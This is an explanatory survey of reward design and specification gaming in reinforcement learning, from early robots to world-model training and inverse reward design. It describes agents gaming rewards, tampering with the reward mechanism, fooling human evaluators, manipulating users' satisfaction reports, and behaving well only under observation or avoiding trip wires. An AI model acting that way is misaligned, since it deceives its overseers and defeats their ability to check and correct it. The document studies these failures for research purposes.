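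The difficulty also comes from the task rather than the agent. A very general agent that only plays board games has an exact reward for each game. The premise therefore supports Dewey's principle only to the extent that people use general agents for work they can't score, which they certainly want to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a hypothetical agent that earns reward for developing widely used software. It could score well by designing addictive interfaces or biasing the measurements of user feedback. Download counts are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the software helped its users.

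### Situations that nobody imagined

Designers test a reward against the situations they think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write in *Inverse Reward Design* that agents inevitably meet new situations, such as unfamiliar terrain, where the same reward may lead to bad behaviour.

This premise is the most closely connected to generality. Mataric's puck-collecting robots distinguished four yes-or-no conditions, so a person could think through all 16 combinations in an afternoon. Twenty conditions would give more than a million combinations, and a home has far more than twenty conditions, including the presence of pets, children and wet patches on the floor.

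But a designer doesn't have to think through a million situations if the reward is right in all of them for the same reason. A penalty for dust on the floor makes sense in almost any room, while a reward for driving towards the wall where dust usually collects makes sense only in rooms where dust collects in the same place. New situations therefore do the most damage when the reward relies on a local sign of success. A general agent gives designers a reason to avoid such shortcuts, although avoiding them slows learning.

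### Later correction

Most reward design has worked by trial and error. Engineers train the agent, look at what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Amodei and colleagues give the example of advertising systems. When a feedback loop breaks an advertising system, the company notices and replaces it, losing only some revenue.

People check on a more autonomous robot less often, so its mistakes can continue for longer. If a robot ruins one object an hour, it ruins one before an hourly check and 168 before a weekly check. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop, and that people can overlook hacking when it takes place inside a larger system. They also contrast machines that control industrial processes directly with systems that only make recommendations, where a person can ignore a bad one. In *Exploratory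 Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) expected AI systems to become so independent that people could not monitor their decisions, just as they cannot check all the arithmetic in a modern computer.

This is a good argument that reward design becomes more important, but a weaker one that it becomes more difficult. With nobody watching the robot, the ball-in-a-cup reward would have been just as hard to write, and the first version would have had the same flaw, but the flaw might never have been corrected. In that sense autonomy raises the standard, because designers must get the reward right on the first attempt instead of the third or fourth.

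A company can also postpone autonomy by training a robot under close watch, stopping the training, testing the finished policy, and only then leaving the robot alone in a house. Because the policy no longer changes, it can't discover a new hack by trial and error, although it may carry out one that the testers missed, or plan a new one if it can plan. The argument that autonomy makes reward design harder is therefore strongest for agents that keep learning after people stop watching.

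Engineers may get an earlier warning by deliberately leaving a tempting flaw in the system and stopping the agent if it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues call this a trip wire, but caution that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

### A reward mechanism within reach

Standard diagrams of reinforcement learning show the reward coming from outside the agent. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can influence the reward only by changing the state that the reward mechanism takes as input. A generalist agent breaks this assumption, because the computer that stores its reward is part of its environment. A robot arm bolted to a table can't reach that computer, but a robot that walks around the building or a software agent with network access might.

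Reward tampering can happen at several points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* distinguishes the feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model evaluates, the model's code, and the memory that holds the resulting reward. For a household robot, these might be the owner's ratings, the camera, the program and a memory cell. Amodei and colleagues infer that nobody can build a perfectly faithful reward for an agent that acts broadly enough, since some sequences of actions physically replace whatever computes the reward. They worry especially about reward loops that include a person, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

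*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further and argues that taking over the reward mechanism is the only correct way for an agent to generalise from its training. It concedes that the agent would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to do this. Besides having a broad range of actions, the agent must therefore know that the mechanism exists and predict that interfering with it will succeed.

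Changing how the agent evaluates its plans is at least a partial solution. Suppose a robot can clean the room, which is worth 10 under its present reward rule, or install a new rule that gives 1,000 for standing still. If it ranks plans by the reward it will eventually receive, it installs the new rule. If it ranks them by the present rule, it cleans, because installing the new rule leaves the room dirty and is worth 0. Amodei and colleagues suggested a similar approach, which penalizes the agent for planning to replace its reward function. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* formalizes the idea and describes design principles that together can prevent tampering from being an instrumental goal, meaning a step that the agent takes because it leads to more reward.

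Even if the robot ranks plans by the present rule, covering the lens still looks like a perfect plan when the rule takes the camera's dust count as its input. The designers must therefore separately protect the information that reaches the rule. The present rule might also be wrong, as the rule that gave +1 for each unit of dust was.

### An evaluator who knows less than the agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the term "reward engineering" from Dewey. In *Reward engineering*, he used it for methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy defined by a machine learning system. He wanted such proxies because detailed human feedback was expensive.

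The expense of careful inspection is the easier half of the problem. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for cleaning a room properly and 12 for sweeping the mess under the rug, which is quicker. A careful inspector checks one attempt in twenty and deducts 100 for a hidden mess. This lowers the average reward for hiding the mess by 5, to 7, which is less than the reward for cleaning properly. Any deduction above 40 would be enough to make proper cleaning more rewarding. A few careful inspections can therefore support many cheap ones, provided that the careful inspector can tell what the robot did.

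In May 2016 Christiano stated the reward engineering problem without this proviso. An agent A interacts with an environment and produces a transcript τ, a record of what happened. An evaluation process takes the transcript and gives a reward r between 0 and 1. The process may consult another agent H any number of times, and H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is how to calculate r so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Christiano considered three approaches and found a weakness in each.

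The first is direct supervision, in which H reads the transcript and scores it. Suppose A has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. A needs to look at only one picture to do this, but H would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure of catching it. Although H is smarter, A knows more about this drawing because A knows how it was made.

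H could ask to see how A made its choice. This is easy to show if A looked something up, but much harder if A memorised the picture during training and reproduces it from its network's weights. Training A to explain itself conflicts with rewarding it for high scores, because a frank explanation will sometimes lower the score.

Imitation avoids scoring, because A learns to do the task the way H does it. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99 per cent of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. A would do best to stack slowly, but H never does, so A has no example to copy. H could slow down, but finding a method that suits a weaker builder may be harder than building the tower. Imitation also requires a way to measure how closely A's work resembles H's. If a second program has to tell A's pictures from H's, it will have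 as much trouble spotting a copied picture as H had.

With inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes H's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A then trains on the inferred reward. But if H always builds perfect towers, its behaviour gives no evidence about how to compare imperfect ones, such as whether a tower should be tall or stable when it can't be both. Even if the program infers a good answer, the result is another reward function that has to evaluate A's work from the outside, so it has the same difficulties as direct supervision.

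This premise requires only that checking the work takes information that the agent has and the evaluator lacks. Unlike the others, it doesn't require the agent to be superhuman, or even as clever as its evaluator. A householder lacks the information to check a plumber's work, but a person can confirm that a door is open without knowing how the robot opened it. Generality matters because it moves agents from tasks like opening the door towards tasks like the plumber's. Christiano was optimistic about the problem, partly because researchers could already study it in experiments as well as in theory.

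### Wouldn't a general agent know what we meant?

An agent clever enough to run a household should also be clever enough to realise that its owner doesn't want dust tipped on the carpet, so generality might also solve the reward design problem it creates.

Richard Loosemore made an argument of this type in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which appeared in the same AAAI volume as Dewey's paper. The title refers to a scenario in which a computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore considered it incoherent to imagine a machine that understands the world in depth but ignores its knowledge that nobody wanted this. He later recalled that people who lost this argument tended to change the scenario so that reinforcement learning controlled the machine, and that Dewey had done so at the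 symposium.

This point is not a valid criticism of Dewey's principle, which was about reinforcement learning from the start. The training algorithm strengthens dumping because dumping gets more reward than cleaning, regardless of what the robot knows about its owner's wishes. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, illustrates the difference between knowing and wanting with an observer who sees a man join a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns what the queue is for, but joins it only if they already want ice cream.

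Loosemore also rejected the premise that reinforcement learning could control a general agent. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* argues that its success in Atari games was no guide to the real world, where control policies are "explosively numerous" and gigantic, sometimes with actions that span years. Reinforcement learning now plays a large part in training general-purpose software agents, which weakens the objection, but it starts from models that have already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, which lends the objection some support.

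Those models also make the original objection stronger than it was in 2014. Byrnes accepts that a model trained to continue human text tends to behave as people do even before it receives any reward. Designers can use such a model in the reward itself, by having it judge whether a robot did what the instruction meant. The objection is then a proposal for writing rewards rather than a reason not to worry about them, and those rewards will be wrong whenever the model judges wrongly.

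### Reward as a cause of behaviour, not its aim

Several of the premises, especially reward tampering, seem to assume that the agent wants reward and looks for ways to get it. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this assumption is wrong for the usual training methods. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. This changes what the agent does next time, but the agent need not care about reward or know that it exists. A robot that has always earned its reward by picking up dust becomes disposed to pick up dust. If it never covered its camera during training, training never strengthened that behaviour.

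As an analogy, Byrnes notes that many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect it to be rewarding, and that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. These people act on their present values and turn down a reward they could have.

Some readers agreed with much of this but thought Turner had stated it too strongly. They pointed out that reinforcement learning is a way of posing a problem, and that the methods for solving it vary too much for one claim to cover them all. One commenter was willing to accept that agents will not *necessarily* come to value their reward, but saw no argument that ruled it out. An agent that explicitly predicts reward and searches for plans that score well is much closer to the older picture of an agent that pursues reward than a robot with trained habits is. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test whether actual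 models aim at reward.

If Turner is right, the premise about a reward mechanism within reach is much weaker, because an agent could have access to the mechanism and no inclination to use it. The premise about a wider choice still holds. A vacuum robot could learn the dumping routine without any desire for reward. It would only need to spill dust by accident a few times in training and earn reward each time for picking it up again.

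The objection makes reward design look harder in one way. In a 2015 book quoted in the comments on *We need a field of reward function design*, the roboticist Murray Shanahan writes that a suitably designed reward function would ensure an AI's benevolence. Byrnes replies that this confuses the reward function with the agent's goals. If the two differ, a designer has to predict what goals a reward will produce, and a reward that perfectly describes the intended goal may not instil it.

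### "Reward is enough" and the era of experience

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagined a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness. To do well, it would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, language to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. They thought many other rewards, such as positive feedback from the user, would produce similar abilities, and that the path to general intelligence may therefore be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal".

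This is compatible with Dewey's principle, though it can sound like the opposite, because Silver and colleagues were asking which rewards make an agent intelligent, while Dewey was asking which rewards make it do what people want. If many different rewards lead to the same abilities, a robot's skill is not evidence that its reward was a good one. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness and with excellent social intelligence might encourage children to make less mess, stay out of the kitchen, or be afraid of it. *Reward is not enough* objects that any useful version of the robot would need constraints in addition to cleanliness. Silver and colleagues allow for this, since a reward can combine several objectives, and they suggest that people could judge the cleanliness through occasional inspections.

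In a 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton expected future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards drawn from measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. They acknowledged that an agent with one such reward would not do whatever its user wanted, so they proposed that a neural network choose and combine the measurements according to the user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. Optimisation would happen at two levels, with the agent maximising the measurements and the network choosing measurements that lead to satisfied users.

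Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the agent is rewarded for the user's sleep regardless of its cause, it could drug the user. A powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off.

Satisfaction reports are supposed to catch such failures, and for weak agents they probably would, since no user would stay satisfied with a paint shaker for long. But an agent can also influence these reports. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* makes the general point that when a person helps to correct the reward during learning, an agent can manipulate the learning process by manipulating the person. For example, a fitness agent might find it easier to persuade its user that they feel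 better than to get them to exercise.

Byrnes considers train-and-repair a great approach for today and expects it to remain one for a while. He argues that it fails when an agent plans well enough to work around the repair, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed will pack a lunch. The agent would then behave well under observation, and its designers would see nothing to correct. The argument assumes that the agent has come to want something its designers didn't intend, and that nothing else in its training, such as a large amount of human text, has given it ordinary human scruples. Byrnes grants that the second assumption is false of present language models, but his prediction is about a different kind of agent, one that learns almost entirely from reward. Silver and Sutton's chapter also only sketches such agents, so neither side could test the systems under discussion.

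*Reward Function Design* offers human social instincts as evidence that a better reward function exists, since people learn partly from rewards in the brain and most of them care about others. Byrnes doesn't claim to have such a function, and nobody yet understands the human one well enough to copy it. Byrnes proposes moving away from rewards that depend only on visible behaviour, because an agent can satisfy those by merely looking kind.

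## 2016 to 2019: failures of deep reinforcement learning in games, simulators and robot arms

In 2014 a designer could still imagine most of what a learning robot might do. Mataric's puck collectors chose among five ready-made behaviours, and the ball-in-a-cup arm varied a movement that a person had shown it. Deep reinforcement learning, which spread quickly over the next few years, uses a neural network with many layers as the policy. The network may have millions of adjustable numbers and can turn joint angles or screen images directly into actions, so it can produce movements that nobody designed or demonstrated.

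Simulators also gave these policies far more practice. Suppose random variation produces some odd strategy once in a million attempts. A robot that makes 100 attempts, about as many as the ball-in-a-cup arm needed, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying it. In 380 million attempts, a number that one research team's hide-and-seek agents reached, the strategy would appear about 380 times. The training algorithm would strengthen it whenever it earned more reward than usual.

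### Points without end

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats but score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although the agent's boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

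In a table of benchmark results, the boat's score would have made it look like a strong racer, but anyone who watched it could see that it wasn't racing.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post, treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That description fits the circling bicycle of 1998 better, because the score in CoastRunners was the whole reward, as the smallest distance was in the first version of ball-in-a-cup. If the reward had been for net progress round the course, the agent would have earned nothing for circling.

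An agent that played the Atari game Q\*bert did something similar in 2018, using a bug that the game's original developers had not known about. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that it completed the first level with a specific sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points. The record score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Whether this was a failure depends on the purpose of the training. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a researcher who uses Atari games only to compare algorithms may not care how an agent gets its points.

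### The underside of a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, taught a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. When only a finished stack earned reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick.

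The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate stages. In the final version, the arm earned 0.125 per step for having its fingertips close to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having it on top of the other brick. They reasoned that the brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it.

Whether a height reward teaches the arm to lift the brick depends on where on the brick the height is measured. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues at one point used the wrong reference point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's underside, which ends up in the air when the brick is upside down. They note that a fuller description of success would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom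 face to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer can easily leave out one of these conditions, because nobody would mention them when asking a person to stack bricks.

During the design, the arm also sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. At other times it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Under the final reward, holding the brick right next to its destination earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a whole attempt, while policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. But holding on to the brick is a local optimum, like lifting the ball on the racket in ball paddling, so training can get stuck there.

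Popov and colleagues show these failures clearly in a video. In simulation, their finished policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that the arm could learn without intermediate rewards, using only the reward for stacking, when attempts began partway through a successful movement.

### A hand in front of the camera

People can often recognise a good grasp even if they can't define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a reward model for simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.

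OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from a flat picture taken from one angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

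Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human comparisons throughout training stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New comparisons help when the reward model predicts the evaluators' judgments incorrectly. In the grasping task, the evaluators' judgments were themselves wrong, so more comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake.

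The evaluators lacked information rather than intelligence, as in Paul Christiano's example of the copied drawing. During training, the robot only needed to produce an image that people mistook for success. Researchers can look up the exact distance between the hand and the object in a simulator, but they have no such record in a real kitchen. Vision-language models that judged real robots from video later made similar mistakes.

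### Flaws in the simulator

Simulators make long training practical, but an agent can earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples from digital evolution, a method that copies and randomly varies a population of programs and keeps those with the highest scores. Some examples are much older than deep reinforcement learning, which suggests that a broad search is enough to find such errors, even without a large network. All four cases below took place in software.

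| Task | Flaw in the simulation | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming (Karl Sims, 1994) | Errors in the calculation of movement built up when body parts moved fast | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water |
| Stopping a landing aircraft gently (Robert Feldt, 1997) | Forces too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero | Brakes that applied enormous force and got a perfect score |
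| Walking around walls in the video game NERO | A little-known bug in the game engine | Robots that wiggled their way up the walls |
| Moving a soft robot along the ground (Nick Cheney and colleagues) | The program simulated creatures with few cells in coarser time steps | Tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps and moved along on the upward push that corrected the error |

Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions to a hard task appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. A less extreme exploit might have been mistaken for ordinary progress.

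In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described the problem in a simulated two-team game of hide-and-seek. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

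The researchers didn't expect any more new strategies. But after 380 million rounds, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move both across the floor. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building the shelter.

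The seekers did find the hiders, so the reward rule was correct. Box surfing relied on an error in the simulator's physics, and a real robot could not do it. Baker and colleagues nevertheless count it as one of six stages of skill, while also listing it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. Another exploit did involve the reward. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly if nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. The final reward included a penalty of 10 for going too far outside.

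The agents' behavior was hard to infer from their rewards, because one team's gain was the other's loss and both could improve while the scores stayed level. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Even then, box surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments are consistent with this. *Emergent tool use* reports that agents trained with much smaller batches of experience per update never even learned to lock the ramps away in the time allowed.

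The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are still relevant to it because the underlying fault is a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the software running the roads has no security holes.

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. Lehman and colleagues recount that the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures in the laboratory and by using manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it worked less well. The case shows that a search can exploit unmodelled details of real equipment too, although it was not a hack of the usual kind, because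 the circuit performed the task Thompson had set.

### Robots that practise in a learned simulator

Researchers now often train robot policies inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, often as video. This lets the policy practise without wearing out a robot, but the policy can exploit the network's errors as it would exploit bugs in a hand-written simulator. In an early example, quoted in the discussion of Victoria Krakovna's post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an agent trained in a learned version of a game in which monsters shot fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball vanish while it was still forming.

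Suppose one policy picks up a cup in 60 per cent of real attempts and another in 20 per cent, but the world model predicts 65 per cent for the first and 90 for the second. Training in the world model then favours the worse policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitability as a reversal of this kind:

J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) in the model,

where π and π′ are two policies, J is the real expected return and Ĵ is the predicted one. The paper proves that some such pair almost always exists when the set of policies is large, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. It also proves that for any such pair, one could keep the real physics and write a faulty reward that reverses the same two policies. Exploiting a world model is in this sense a relative of reward hacking. But the theorem doesn't show that training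 will find the pair, or that the loss will be large.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a world model predicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails. They attribute the growth of such errors to two causes. The model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so small mistakes accumulate, and as the policy changes, its actions become less like those in the model's training data. To reduce these errors, they started some of the attempts generated by the world model close to the critical moment and retrained the model on attempts by the improved policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method with the same amount of data reached 50.9 per cent and did not improve success on the longest tasks.

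Released world models seem biased towards predicting success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, examined four and found that they often made success-like predictions for actions that had failed. In tests with a physical arm, a model whose extra training included only successful demonstrations made success-like predictions for 90 per cent of failures. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced this to 33 per cent.

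The effect on real robots can be large. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compared policies trained in a world model before and after a repair. Each policy had 50 real trials in each of four scenes, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0 to 76.5 per cent overall, and from 14 to 62 per cent in a two-step task.

This doesn't prove that the first policy had learned to exploit the model, because it may just have learned less from inaccurate predictions. Flawed world models can still be useful. In real-robot tests in *GroundedDream* (2026), training in the unimproved world model raised success by 8 percentage points over the starting policy, and training in the improved one raised it by 20. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation in a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where predicted and actual returns were close.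 This is probably because the agent predicted only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step.

### What sixty examples can show

Krakovna began collecting cases like these in 2018. The original post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limited the list to behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By April 2020 the list had around 60 entries, some merged from older lists and others sent in by researchers.

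The list is good evidence that these failures are varied and that they recur. Agents found loopholes in games, physics engines and human judgement, through both evolution and reinforcement learning. Similar failures also appeared years apart in projects that had little else in common. For example, a simulated bicycle circled for reward in 1998, and a simulated boat did the same in 2016.

The list can't show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody counted the projects in which it didn't. Sixty cases would be 6 per cent of 1,000 projects but 0.06 per cent of 100,000. Growth in the list wouldn't establish a trend either, since it would also grow if more people trained agents or if more of them heard about the list. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so their sample is no more representative. Such collections can also understate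 the problem, because Lehman and colleagues note that most of these stories had spread only by word of mouth, and a hack that nobody noticed can't appear on any list.

The cases are also weak evidence for Dewey's claim about generality and autonomy, because most of these agents learned a single task or game, and researchers examined the results before anyone relied on them. From the puck collectors to the hide-and-seek agents, the clearest increase was in the range of behaviour that training could search.

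### Are these just bugs?

One can see these fixes as ordinary debugging. Sims patched the physics, Popov and colleagues corrected the reward, and adding a few white lines fixed the problem of the apparent grasp. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe trial and error as the usual way for experts to design step-by-step rewards, so a faulty first version is to be expected. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in exploits, because they reveal faults that might otherwise have stayed in the simulator. The exploit in Feldt's aircraft brake simulation, for example, led to new methods of software testing.

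Repairs largely worked in the known cases, although one was not always enough. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures' scores rose almost tenfold. This looked like a breakthrough until he watched the creatures, which were long poles with a heavy top that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists patched their model of carbon after simulated evolution had placed every atom at the same point in space. They gave up on the collaboration when the next result broke a different physical law.

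Someone must notice a hack before anyone can fix it. Charles Ofria studied mutation in populations of self-copying programs and wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate in the population rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

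Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could copy faster afterwards. The programs had no concept of a test, but selection favoured those that passed it. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring how fast each line of descent copied itself in the main environment.

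Ofria discovered the problem because he could see the population's copying rate separately from the test. In most of the other cases, researchers could also tell immediately that something was wrong by looking at the boat, the brick or the creature. Trial and error works well when failures are this easy to see, but less well when the check misses the same errors as the reward, as happened when people judged the grasping robot through a single camera.

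## 2016 to 2021: treating the written reward as evidence about the goal

When the brick-stacking arm flipped its brick over, the researchers corrected the reward and the arm went back to maximising it. From 2016, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a robot should instead treat the reward a designer writes, or the behaviour a designer demonstrates, as evidence about the intended goal, and remain unsure about anything the evidence doesn't settle.

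### A game with one informed player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from behaviour. However, a robot that watched its owner have coffee each morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in the cooperative game would want its owner to have coffee.

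In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who considers only this turn makes two staples. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses 0.02 on the human's turn but raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

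A good teacher doesn't always do the task in the most rewarding way, although inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that demonstrators do. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward settings, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that only maximised reward.

The game leaves out much of the practical difficulty, because real users don't have a list of reward parameters to send. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an efficient solution to the game might have the user send these parameters in an agreed code, after which both players could run ordinary reinforcement learning.

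### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this approach to designers who do write down a reward. They assumed that the more a proxy reward produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, the more likely a designer is to choose it. They assumed nothing about how well the proxy works elsewhere.

To put this into mathematics, describe an attempt by its features φ, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, w·φ. The designer writes the weights w̃, while the true weights are w\*. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

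P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks the best available proxy. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives the probability that some set of weights w is the true one:

P(w\* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a reward that scored all behaviour highly would seem to explain any proxy.

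For example, suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on a map with two routes, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. The designer can choose between two proxy rewards. Both subtract 1 for each square of dirt, but one subtracts 3 for each square of grass and the other subtracts 1. The designer chooses the one that subtracts 3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route.

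If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the designer would then write this proxy with probability 99.8 per cent. If the true penalty is 1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability falls to 12 per cent. A robot that began with even odds on the two penalties should now be 89 per cent sure that the penalty is 3.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. The training map had no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy the designer writes. Any weight on lava is multiplied by zero, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change, even if the written reward includes a number for it.

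### Going round the unknown squares

Suppose the robot then meets a map with a strip of unfamiliar terrain between it and its target. It can go straight across, over two squares of dirt and two unknown squares, or go round over eight squares of dirt. It considers three values for an unknown square equally likely:

| Value of an unknown square | Straight across | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
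| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −2 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −22 | −8 |

A robot that took the proxy literally, with no charge for the unknown squares, would go straight across. So would a robot that maximised the average, because averaging over possible rewards amounts to planning with the mean reward and ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of possible weights from its beliefs and choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

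ξ\* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ).

This version picks the worst weights separately for each state sₜ along the route. It was more robust than picking one set of weights for the whole route, probably because a small sample of weights may not contain a set that is bad for every terrain. The results also depended on the reference point, because which weights are worst depends on what counts as zero. Measuring features relative to their average in training worked best.

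Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid, by measuring how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps had 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava, but its designer had never considered lava. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

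In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square. The designer assigned rewards of +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. When the proxy was a direct function of the 50 numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. For example, if a map had 20 lava squares and the classifier labelled each as the target 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false target would be 64 per cent.

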